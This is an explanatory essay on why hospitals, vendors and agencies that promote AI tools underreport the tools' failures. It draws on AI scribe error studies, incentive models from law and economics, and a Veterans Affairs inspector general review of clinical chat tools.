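# Why organizations that promote an AI system underreport its failures

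## The path of a failure report and who controls it

Underreporting of AI failures means reporting fewer failures of an artificial intelligence (AI) system than one should, whether intentionally or not. Users see the system fail. Managers, engineers and lawyers then decide whether to record the failure, what to call it and whom to tell. Some of them may belong to the adoption team, whose job is to get the system used or sold. A team or company that both promotes a system and reports on its failures has a dual role.

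An invented case shows where reports disappear. A hospital's AI team introduces an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note for the physician to check and sign. A patient mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell. The draft leaves this out, the physician signs it, and two months later a colleague relying on the note prescribes amoxicillin, a penicillin. If a pharmacist happens to know the patient and stops the prescription, the hospital has had a near miss, meaning a failure that could have caused harm but did not. If the patient takes the drug and reacts, it has had an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm.

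Real scribes do make errors of this kind. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial products. They verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes, and failures clustered in areas including allergy and medication information. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor and colleagues (2026) had physicians at the University of California, Davis, rate 356 draft notes from their own visits. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts, and 5.3% contained an error that could do serious harm if left uncorrected.

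### Four steps, four sets of priorities

An outsider learns of the missing allergy only after four steps, which make up the reporting chain. Someone notices that the allergy is missing, someone attributes the error to the tool, someone records it inside the hospital, and someone sends the record out.

The physician who signs the note is the first person expected to notice an error. Her department measures her by patients seen and notes closed on time, and nobody counts the errors she finds in drafts. Omissions are also hard to see. Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues audited wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone calls. An attentive reader can catch that error, but nothing on the page shows that an allergy is missing. In the Davis pilot, physicians made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply editing data, though some of those drafts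 may have needed none.

After the pharmacist's call, someone has to decide whether the system, its user or something else caused the failure, a decision called attribution. The tool dropped the allergy, the first physician signed the note without restoring it, and the second never asked the patient. In this hospital the complaint goes to the AI team, whose director answers to the board for the share of physicians using the scribe. Hospital policy makes the signing physician responsible for the note, so the team can close the case as a user's review error without lying. Better evidence seldom settles such cases. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, note that reports about medical AI devices rarely separate the AI's contribution to a failure from the effects of hardware, data transfer, workflow and user factors.

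Whether a failure is recorded depends on whoever handles the hospital's incident reports. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, a study of the people who file and process such reports, found that this is often a unit manager with several other duties. The manager's superiors look at staffing and budget. If she files the case under "documentation", nobody who later searches for AI failures will find it. She may also receive no report at all. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined a large US hospital system where physicians could type feedback inside the scribe app. Physicians gave feedback on 467 of 50,123 encounters, or 0.93%. Of 470 physicians, 415 sent none, and one wrote 151 of the comments. The paper warns against treating the lack of feedback as satisfaction, since physicians may fix an error without reporting it.

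Whoever controls this step can also decide what counts as a failure. *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) describes a plastics plant that the US workplace safety regulator cited in 1997. The plant's human resources manager had treated injuries as recordable only if they required hospitalization, cost more than $200 to treat or led to three doctor's appointments. The log therefore omitted all other injuries without anyone falsifying an entry.

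The hospital's risk manager and its lawyers decide whether to share the record outside the hospital. Their employer judges them on claims avoided and legal deadlines met. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that lawyers are cautious because a plaintiff needs a written account of harm, and a court can order a company to hand it over. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI harms, yet even he advises companies to collect incidents internally and let counsel turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That advice would improve internal records but give outsiders little new information. The law seldom requires a report either. The error the pharmacist caught, for example, would fall below the severity at which the European Union's AI Act requires one.

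### How modest losses multiply

The chain is an old idea in occupational health. Azaroff and colleagues took it from an Australian model of "filters", partial barriers that can keep a workplace injury from being counted in national statistics. In one survey they cite, of 98 employees at several industrial facilities, more than 85% had work-related symptoms or injuries, but fewer than 5% had officially reported a problem.

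Arithmetic explains much of such a gap. The share of failures that reaches outsiders is the product of four shares:

share reaching outsiders = noticed × attributed × recorded × sent

Suppose staff notice 70% of the scribe's failures, attribute 60% of those to the tool, record 50% of those and send 50% of the records outside the hospital. Out of 100 failures, staff notice 70, attribute 42 to the scribe and record 21, and about 10 reach an outsider (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.105). The hospital's capture rate, the share of failures that enter its records, is 21%. The systematic review *Global reporting and underreporting of occupational diseases* defines the underreporting rate as unreported cases divided by all cases. By that formula, the rate is 79% in the hospital's own log and close to 90% for an outside reader.

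None of the four people had to lie, and none of them sees the total. Because the rates at each step multiply, small changes have a large effect. If every rate were ten percentage points higher, about 20 failures would reach the public instead of 10. A mild reluctance that lowered those higher rates by ten points each would therefore halve what the public learns. Multiplication also limits what a remedy at a single step can achieve. A law that made the hospital forward every record would raise the total only to 21, because the other 79 failures never became records of AI failures.

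In the filter model, fewer reports survive each step and a larger share of them describe serious failures, so outsiders see an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 10 of the 100 failures are serious, and staff pass along serious ones 80% of the time at each step but minor ones only 50% of the time. About 4 serious and 6 minor failures reach outsiders, who would conclude that four failures in ten are serious when the true figure is one in ten. Legal risk can have the opposite effect at the last step, because lawyers have the most reason to withhold the most serious cases.

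Calculating a capture rate, the share of failures that get recorded, requires knowing the true number of failures, which depends on how failure is defined. Fox and colleagues had AI models review the same sample of notes under different standards, and the share of notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%. A hospital that recorded failures in 20 of every 100 notes could claim a capture rate of 71% under the strictest standard and 21% under the loosest. A capture rate therefore means little without the definition of failure, and whoever chooses that definition can change the rate substantially.

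### Three kinds of dual role

A developer that reports on its own product has the plainest conflict of interest, because a published failure can cost it sales. It also knows things nobody else does, such as whether an omission found at one hospital has also turned up at others. Customers often depend on the developer even for basic figures. In the Davis pilot, the editing data came from the vendor, which could supply note-by-note data for only 960 of 7,545 notes because of technical problems. Several scribe vendors have published evaluations of their own products. Fox and colleagues found that none of the vendor evaluations they cite came with the full method behind its numbers. Their lead author works at the company Composo, and they tested none of their own products.

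An organization that bought an AI tool has different incentives from the vendor. The hospital doesn't sell the scribe, and in a contract dispute it may be glad to blame the vendor. But its executives chose the tool and perhaps announced the hours it would save, and an injured patient will sue the hospital too. The hospital may also lack independent monitoring. *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) reports that 23% of the hospitals surveyed did not monitor their imaging AI once it was in use. Among the 95 that did, 16% relied on the AI vendor for monitoring and 45% combined the vendor's monitoring with their own, so the vendor was involved in detecting failures at about six in ten of them.

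The conflict is most personal for an internal team that reports on its own rollout. A director who championed a bad AI scribe may lose their budget or job over a failure the hospital can survive. Chief AI Officers at US federal agencies have a similar dual role. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) recast them as "change agents and AI advocates" and also made them responsible for mitigating the risks of higher-impact AI. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, from Brookings, lists both compliance and championing the agency's AI strategy among their duties. Mitigating risk is a wider task than reporting failures, so the post does not exactly combine promotion with reporting, but an officer responsible for mitigating risk will probably hear about failures early.

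When an AI tool fails at a hospital, a physician may complain to the AI team, which asks the vendor. The vendor replies that the tool works as designed, and the hospital's lawyer relies on the answers from both the team and the vendor.

### Other reasons a report goes missing

A missing report does not prove a conflict of interest. It has at least four other possible explanations, which require different remedies.

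| Explanation | In the allergy case | What should bring the report back |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | The AI team closes the case as a user error because a tool failure would count against the rollout | Someone with no stake in the rollout classifies the case |
| Fear of blame | The physician keeps quiet because she signed the note | Protection from discipline for those who report |
| Unclear definitions | Nobody knows whether an omission that a pharmacist caught counts | A written definition that covers near misses |
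| No channel | The incident form has no place for AI tools | A field on the form and a named recipient |
| No time | The physician fixes the note and calls in the next patient | A shorter form, or paid time to fill it in |

Research on hospital reporting supports explanations for underreporting that don't depend on anyone promoting a system. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* attributes nurses' underreporting to workload, limited feedback and a culture of blame. Definitions of an incident also vary. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, while the EU's term "serious incident" covers only harm that has happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses,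 so a hospital that wanted to share the near miss its pharmacist caught would have no obvious place to send it.

Lack of time only partly explains why users don't give feedback. Most of the Davis physicians rated fewer than the 20 notes the project team had asked for, even though they were volunteers, the rating form took a median of 38 seconds, and the team sent repeated reminders.

The explanations are also hard to separate because several can apply in one office at once. Azaroff and colleagues quote a list of obstacles to honest injury logs that includes sheer neglect, untrained record-keepers and management bonuses tied to low injury rates. An adoption team that designs the feedback form, defines failure and sets the budget for reviewing notes can also leave everyone else with "no channel" or "no time". The physician may see this as an administrative gap, but it may have started as a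 choice by people with something to lose.

Comparing reports about different tools can help separate lack of time from a conflict of interest. Lack of time should reduce reports about every kind of tool, whereas a conflict of interest should reduce them most where the person who decides what happens to a report also has a stake in the product. If a hospital diligently logs faulty infusion pumps but rarely logs AI scribe errors, there is some reason to suspect a conflict of interest. The gap could also arise because staff have had decades to learn what a faulty pump looks like.

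### What public databases collect

Anyone outside the hospital who wants to know how often scribes fail will probably turn to a public AI incident database. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the three main databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which groups news reports about AI. The other 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which editors curate. Both accept submissions from the public, but the AI Incident Database, like the OECD monitor, builds its entries from news coverage. Its editor Daniel Atherton says in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI has harmed. The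 AIAAIC Repository defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes failures that stay in a hospital's files.

The organizations best placed to see AI failures disclose few of them. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics cases from the AIAAIC Repository, found that victims and the general public were the largest source of disclosure. Developers and the organizations using their systems disclosed few cases, and the researchers acknowledge that internal failures are underrepresented as a result. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents the researchers could match to securities filings. After eight years, McGregor concedes that companies and governments have not shared their own incident data in the way he had hoped.

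An OECD entry on scribes, *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), is an example of what gets into the databases. According to its summary, clinicians at the health care provider Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, say that software from the company Abridge often writes inaccurate notes that they have to correct. The summary doesn't give the number of inaccurate notes or the total number of notes. The invented patient might get an entry if she reacted to the drug and her family called a reporter, but almost certainly not if the pharmacist stopped the prescription. Trends in the databases also need to be read with care. Reports of AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and Atherton attributes part of the rise to journalists paying more attention to AI.

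## Incentives when one team both promotes a system and reports on it

Companies and hospitals seldom volunteer their AI failures, and simple arithmetic can explain much of the silence. Suppose the hospital's AI team has learned that the scribe dropped the penicillin allergy. The team can report the failure, or it can close the case and hope that nobody else finds out. If it considers only its own interests, it will report when

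c < pL + r

Here c is the immediate downside of reporting: physicians who stop using the scribe, an awkward board meeting, and hours of paperwork. The variable p is the chance that a hidden failure comes out anyway, L is the added loss to the team if it does, and r is any credit for reporting, such as praise or a lighter penalty.

Suppose reporting a failure causes the team 10 units of trouble (c = 10), being caught hiding one causes 40 (L = 40), and reporting earns no credit (r = 0). If the chance of exposure is p = 0.1, silence brings an expected 4 units of trouble, so the team stays silent. If p = 0.3, silence brings an expected 12 units, so the team reports. The switch comes at p = 0.25. Harsher punishment is a weak substitute for a higher chance of exposure, since at p = 0.1, L would have to exceed 100 before the team reported. A credit of more than 6 would also lead the team to report.

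The makeup of c matters. Suppose 8 of its 10 units are damage to the rollout and 2 are paperwork. Someone with no stake in the rollout bears only the 2 units of paperwork, so they report even at p = 0.1, where the expected loss is 4. If 2 units are damage and 8 are paperwork, the same person bears 8 units against that expected loss of 4 and also stays silent. In that case, the hospital would do better to shorten the form than to change who fills it in.

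The condition is a version of one from the economics of law enforcement. In Kaplow and Shavell's model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), people who have caused harm confess only if the penalty for confessing is no higher than the penalty for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the penalty for getting caught is 40 and the chance is 10%, the penalty for confessing can be at most 4, a discount of 90%. With a 30% chance, a discount of 70% is enough. A regulator can offer such discounts because it no longer has to investigate the people who confess, and the discounts don't weaken deterrence as long as the reduced penalty equals the expected one. Kaplow and Shavell think real discounts are often too small. They add that some people underestimate their chance of getting caught, and others don't know they have done anything reportable,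 such as a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin.

Conscience also affects c. *Evidence Suppression by Prosecutors* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2018) models another dual role. Prosecutors advance their careers by winning cases, but they must also hand over evidence that helps the defendant. Each prosecutor in the model weighs the career gain against the discomfort of knowingly convicting an innocent person, and nobody else can observe how strong that discomfort is. Similarly, when an AI team files no reports, outsiders can't tell whether it has nothing to report or doesn't mind keeping quiet.

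### Why a team may prefer not to look

The team also decides how hard to look for failures, and even an honest team has an incentive not to look hard. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) note in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that firms can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but fear often deters them. During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the review.

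*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the Coors case to introduce a model of a firm's decision to investigate itself. An investigation leaves documents and may produce a whistleblower, so the regulator becomes more likely to discover whatever the firm doesn't fix. In one example, the regulator detects a violation 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% of the time if it has not.

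Suppose a violation does 30 units of harm and carries a fine of 100. A firm that has investigated expects to pay 30 in fines, equal to the harm, so it will fix any problem that costs less than 30 to repair. A firm that never investigated expects to pay 15. If the repair costs 20, society gains 10 when the firm finds and fixes the problem, but the firm loses 5 and must also pay for the audit. If the repair costs more than 30, the firm won't make it, and investigating only doubles the expected fine.

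The AI team faces the same choice. Take the case of p = 0.3, in which it reports every failure it knows about, at a cost of 10 each. Suppose that a failure the team never discovered would come out only 15% of the time, and that the hospital would treat honest ignorance half as harshly as concealment, with a loss of 20. Not knowing then costs the team 3 on average. Each discovery leaves it 7 units worse off, before it counts the hours spent reading old notes. In general, if the team gets nothing out of fixing the fault, it looks only when

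k + min(c − r, pL) < qM

where k is the cost of the search per failure found, q the chance that an undiscovered failure comes out, and M the loss if it does. The middle term is the cheaper of reporting and hiding, since a team that knows about a failure can choose between them.

Punishing known failures more than unknown ones is common. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that in criminal enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, a firm faces a heavier penalty if it knew about a harm and left it alone. They propose instead raising fines for firms that did not investigate. Because a regulator can rarely see how hard a firm looked, they suggest relying on indirect signs. For instance, the regulator could add a surcharge when it finds a harm that the firm would have fixed had it known. It could also reduce the fine when an internal document led it to the violation, because the document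 suggests that the firm was looking.

The EPA instead rewards disclosure through a safe harbor, a rule that limits penalties for those who report promptly and in good faith. Its 1995 policy waives the part of a fine that reflects the gravity of the violation if the firm finds the problem through a systematic audit, reports it within 10 days and corrects it within 60. Repeated or seriously harmful violations don't qualify. Because firms have to look for problems before they can disclose them, the reduced fine also encourages them to look. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn, however, that firms may disclose minor problems to draw attention away from serious ones.

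A safe harbor can also be too generous. Guerrero and Innes compared US states' self-audit laws using data on industries from 1989 to 2003. Legal privilege for audit documents and limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it because firms had less reason to prevent violations.

Current proposals for AI do more to encourage organizations to report the failures they know about than to look for others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary database of anonymized reports. A penalty for breaking the disclosure rule would raise L, and anonymity would lower c. But a duty to disclose known failures can discourage organizations from looking for failures, so it works best together with a duty to monitor.

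A hospital could more simply refuse to extend the scribe to another department until the AI team reports the scribe's error rate. The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition*, explains that a demanding standard of proof gives people who want permission to act a reason to investigate. If the standard is too demanding, they expect to fail whatever they find, so they stop investigating.

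### Rewarding what is easy to count

A team can neglect failures without hiding any. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can see only an imperfect measure of each. With two tasks, the worker's pay might be

pay = salary + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the measured results and a₁ and a₂ are the bonus rates. Measurement errors make pay unpredictable, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, this costs

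½ρ(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂²)

where ρ is the worker's dislike of risk and each σ² is the variance of the error in one measure.

Let x₁ be adoption of the scribe and x₂ the search for its failures, with measurement error variances σ₁² and σ₂². Software counts the physicians who use the scribe almost exactly, so σ₁² is close to zero and the hospital can afford a large adoption bonus. The search is far harder to measure, because a month with few recorded failures may mean a good tool, a careless search or luck. With a large σ₂², the hospital can afford only a small bonus for searching, or none. The team then spends its hours on adoption, which pays more, because rereading notes takes time away from signing up physicians.

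Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be on any task that competes with it for attention. This holds even if the employer can measure the competing task perfectly, and the best contract may be a plain salary. Their example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking in favor of whatever the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her students test answers to improve her own rating. Companies including Amazon set targets for AI adoption, and the theory predicts that such targets take time away from looking for failures unless something offsets them.

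Members of an AI team who earn a bonus for adoption may truthfully say they had no time to review notes, even if they lacked time because the bonus led them to spend it on other work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend that an employer who can divide the work between two people give one of them the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest, with weaker ones. The hospital would have an adoption team with targets and a separate group, on a fixed salary, that looks for failures. The argument does not assume that anyone is dishonest. If the hospital is too small to split the work, it can still drop the adoption bonus.

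Managers might prefer to keep one team and measure it better, but the team often holds the data they would need, such as how heavily physicians edit each draft. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (2024) models a worker who knows of an additional measure that helps predict how costly a job will be, and can reveal it before the employer sets the pay. The employer always gains from knowing the measure. The worker loses some of the surplus from jobs that turn out to be easy, but may get enough pay for hard jobs that would otherwise not be worth taking. A team's willingness to share a measure may therefore depend on whether it expects the measure to make its work look hard or easy.

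### Giving opposed causes to different people

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two people with opposed causes may find out more than one neutral investigator who reports on benefits and failures alike. As Stephenson explains their reasoning, a neutral investigator has less incentive to keep searching, knowing that evidence on one side may cancel out evidence on the other and leave the decision where it started.

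An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. The hospital uses the scribe in one department and can expand it, withdraw it or leave things as they are. It can't observe how hard an investigator works, so it pays her only if her findings lead to a change. A search for benefits has a 50% chance of success, as does a search for harms, and if she finds both, the hospital changes nothing. If she looks only for benefits, she has a 50% chance of payment. If she looks for both, she gets paid only when exactly one search succeeds, which also has a 50% chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). She skips the second search because it doesn't raise her chance of payment.

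Now the hospital assigns the search for harms to a different person and pays him if it withdraws the AI scribe. It withdraws the scribe only if he finds harms and his colleague finds no benefits, so searching raises his chance of payment from zero to 25%. If the payment is large enough, he will search, and the hospital will learn of any benefits or harms the two of them find.

Stephenson notes that advocates may suppress evidence, duplicate work or fabricate evidence, but thinks the extra research they do will often outweigh these problems. Emons and Fluet likewise suggest hearing from parties with conflicting interests as one way to counter those who conceal facts. Stephenson adds that the case for advocates weakens when two pieces of evidence are useful only in combination. An error count from the failure group means little without the number of notes the scribe wrote, which the adoption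 team may hold. If the hospital will act only on both figures together, neither side gains by producing its own unless it expects the other side to do the same.

The hospital could also pay for only one kind of finding. In *Brave New Data* (2026), a model of payments for evidence, rewarding findings on both sides works best when evidence is cheap to gather, but rewarding only one side works best as evidence becomes more expensive. People who lean the other way then look for evidence against their own view. A bonus for confirmed failures alone could therefore lead the scribe's enthusiasts to look for its failures. If they search hard and find none, the hospital learns from that too. The drawback is that some bonuses would go to people who would not have changed the hospital's decision whatever they found.

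### When companies volunteer bad news

Economic theory gives more reason for hope about disclosure by whole companies. In separate articles published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why sellers may reveal even unflattering facts. Suppose five AI scribe vendors have measured failure rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per 100 notes, and each can prove its rate at no cost. If none of them publishes, hospitals assume the average, 3, so the vendors with rates of 1 and 2 gain by publishing. Hospitals then assume that the remaining vendors average 4, so the vendor with a rate of 3 publishes too. The last two average 4.5, so the vendor with a rate of 4 also gains by publishing. Hospitals can then infer the worst vendor's rate from its silence.

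The argument depends on buyers knowing that every seller has a figure. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it fails when some firms have no information and outsiders cannot tell which ones. Suppose failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 10 per 100 notes, and half the vendors have never measured theirs. Vendors that know their rate is above about 5.9 stay silent, and hospitals assume a rate of 5.9 for every silent vendor. Out of 100 vendors, 50 have no figure and average 5, while about 21 are hiding rates that average 7.9, so the 71 silent vendors average 5.9. A vendor with a rate of 9 therefore benefits because other vendors have not measured theirs. If 90% of vendors had measured their rates, the cutoff would rise to about 7.6 and a smaller share of them would stay silent.

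Dye's version fits AI better. The Pew survey found that some hospitals don't monitor their AI, so a hospital that publishes no failures may not have looked for any. A company that does look has a reason to keep its monitoring quiet, because outsiders who know about it will interpret silence as bad news. Requiring firms to state whether and how they monitor would restore some of the pressure to disclose.

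Buyers also need to trust the figures. Unless a vendor publishes its full method, a hospital can't tell whether a reported failure rate is low because the system rarely fails or because the vendor defines failure leniently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends requiring AI companies to publish information about their systems, together with independent checks of their safety claims.

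### Independence against information

These arguments mostly favor taking reporting away from the adoption team, but this has a drawback. Physicians complain to the people who can fix the scribe and know how it works, so a separate office hears less. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) analyzes a similar trade-off for a leader who must choose between an adviser with similar views but imprecise information and a more biased adviser who knows more.

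Suppose the scribe fails 100 times. The dual-role team sees 90 of the failures, and a separate office sees 50 and files every one. With c = 10, L = 40 and r = 0 as before, the results are:

| | Failures seen | Filed at p = 0.1 | Filed at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-role team | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Separate office | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Separating promotion from reporting produces 50 more reports than combining them when hidden failures seldom come out, but 40 fewer when they come out more often. The case for separation is therefore strongest where outsiders are unlikely to discover a failure themselves, such as an omission in a note that nobody rereads.

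The jump from 0 to 90 is artificial, because some failures are more embarrassing to report than others. If c varies evenly between 0 and 20 across failures, the dual-role team files 18 reports at p = 0.1 and 54 at p = 0.3. Separating the roles still does much better at p = 0.1 and now does only slightly worse at p = 0.3.

A hospital can have both the AI team and a separate office report failures. If the office finds half of all failures on its own, any failure the team hides has at least a 50% chance of being discovered. The team then expects to lose 20 by hiding a failure, so it reports all 90 of the failures it sees. The office finds perhaps 5 of the 10 that the team missed, which brings the total to 95. The office is more useful here as a check on the team than as a source of reports.

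That total assumes that both groups keep searching as hard as before, but Stephenson points out that each may leave the work to the other. A reviewer who trusts the first investigator may accept the result without checking it, and an investigator who expects a thorough review may be less careful. It may also be possible to gain independence without losing access. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this.

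### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is that promoters often want to know about faults. A director who hopes to have the scribe in every department next year can't afford to let physicians lose patience with it, and an early report gives the vendor time to fix the problem. Kaplow and Shavell mention a similar benefit for toxic spills, where early warning can limit the damage. If g is the value of an early repair to the team, the condition becomes

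c < pL + r + g

At p = 0.1, the team reports if g is above 6. The same benefit can also justify the effort of looking for failures. But only the engineers and the vendor need to hear about a fault for it to be repaired, so an enthusiastic promoter may keep excellent internal records and still send nothing to outsiders.

Delay, however, favors silence. The team bears c as soon as it reports a failure, while L may arrive years later. If the director sees an even chance of having moved to another job by then, a loss of 40 counts as 20. At p = 0.3, the expected loss from silence falls from 12 to 6, which is less than c, so the director keeps quiet.

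The model also allows only reporting and silence, but a real team can file the case under another name. Suppose that recording the missing allergy as the physician's review error brings an immediate loss of 1 unit and halves the later loss to 20, because the team can show that it kept a record. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 7 for relabeling, 10 for an honest report and 12 for silence. At p = 0.1, it is 3 for relabeling and 4 for silence. With these numbers, the team blames the physician in both cases.

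## How failures go unnoticed or get blamed on the user

Hospital staff can report an AI error only if they notice it and know that an AI tool played a part. Both were difficult at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system. VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools for work with patient information: VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician enters patient details and an instruction, such as a request for a visit note, and can copy the answer into the patient's record. After that, VA has no way to tell which records AI helped write.

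### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which doesn't run the programs it inspects, began reviewing the chat tools in October 2025 and warned managers about one patient safety risk before finishing. Its warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), traced VA's health care AI work to an informal collaboration between the acting director of the National AI Institute (a three-person office in the health service) and the chief AI officer in the information technology department. Neither side had coordinated the rollout with the National Center for Patient Safety, which helps oversee VA's patient safety programs. The health service also had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

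VA OIG published its full findings in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The two AI offices encouraged clinical use through tip sheets, presentations and shared libraries of unvetted prompts. The chief AI officer's team also hosted the discussion site for feedback on VA GPT, which had 10,997 active users over 90 days. A clinician with a complaint about VA GPT would probably have taken it to the people promoting the tool.

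VA couldn't measure how often clinicians used the tools for patient care, so the inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared through an app. They classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. In a study the inspectors cite, AI-written clinical text had a 1.5% rate of false statements and left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information. The researchers rated 44% of the false statements and 17% of the omissions as major. VA did not centrally evaluate the output of its own tools.

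Federal policy requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health and safety. VA classified an AI scribe it was piloting as high-impact, so the scribe required testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring, staff training and a way to use feedback from clinicians. VA did not classify its chat tools as high-impact and did not apply those safeguards to them, although most of the clinical prompts asked for a clinical note, which is what a scribe produces. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the user's own responsibility. VA OIG calls the comparison flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text.

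VA has a better argument than the one about the search engine. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that a VA official responded to the January warning by saying that clinicians use AI only for support and that staff make every decision about patient care. If a clinician checks each draft, the AI's output is arguably not the principal basis for anything. But VA classified the scribe as high-impact even though clinicians are supposed to check its drafts too.

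The patient safety center had tried to get involved. Its AI lead told the inspectors that the center had met once about AI with the office that houses the National AI Institute, and that further approaches never led to a joint working group. In 2025 the center also asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares VA's system for reporting safety problems, to add AI to the system's drop-down list of causes, but nobody made a formal decision on the request.

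That system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none, but the tools may still have made errors. The center's AI lead explained that a patient safety manager may file a case according to what happened to the patient. A wrong prescription would then be recorded as a medication error, with no mention of the chat tool that drafted the note. Other clinicians may have corrected errors without filing anything, or never learned that AI had written the text they were reading. The search found nothing about the scribe either, so high-impact status alone may not be enough to get a tool's failures into the main safety records.

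Neither publication describes anyone suppressing a report. The missing label and the missing category could explain most of the underreporting, and they would have had the same effect if a neutral office had run the rollout. Still, the promoters had some influence over both. VA leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access to the tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. They had not consulted the office most likely to ask for better tracking.

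In response to the January warning, VA added the patient safety center to a subcommittee that assesses AI, and the center began planning an AI category for the reporting system and a campaign to teach staff to recognize and report AI-related events. VA's under secretary for health fully accepted two of the June report's three recommendations. The under secretary agreed "in principle" to the other, which was that VA define the permitted clinical uses of chat tools and who oversees them. All three have a target date of April 2027.

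A workgroup co-chaired by the National AI Institute and the chief AI office will write the rules on clinical use and quality checks. Those two offices know the tools best, but they will be helping to decide how much monitoring their own rollout needs. The response promises "transparency mechanisms" but does not commit VA to labeling AI-written notes.

### What federal policy asks of chief AI officers

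One VA AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses similar wording in a policy memorandum to agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). In it, OMB tells agencies to remove barriers to AI, make adoption a priority and let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level."

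Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who has two jobs under the memorandum. The first is to promote AI adoption across the agency, champion its AI goals, and advise its head on AI and on where to invest. The second is to set up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, arrange for those uses to be monitored, and oversee compliance with the rules on risk.

The same officer can waive the safeguards by finding in writing that following the rule would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer can also exempt a small, short pilot by certifying it. Under OMB's rules, the chief AI officer can't delegate waiver decisions, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. A high-impact system also needs an impact assessment, which must be reviewed by someone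 in the agency who did not help develop the system. That reviewer can still be involved in the rollout, and could be a person whose job is to get clinicians to use the tool.

Most of these checks apply only after an agency has classified a use as high-impact. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for certain decisions, including those on patient diagnosis and treatment. An official who concludes otherwise must notify the chief AI officer in writing. A use can still be high-impact even if a human oversees it. Nextgov reports that VA's 2025 inventory listed 367 AI uses, of which 215 were high-impact. The inventory has a category for uses that VA had presumed high-impact and then decided were not, but it was empty, so VA had not recorded the chat tools as an exception that needed explaining.

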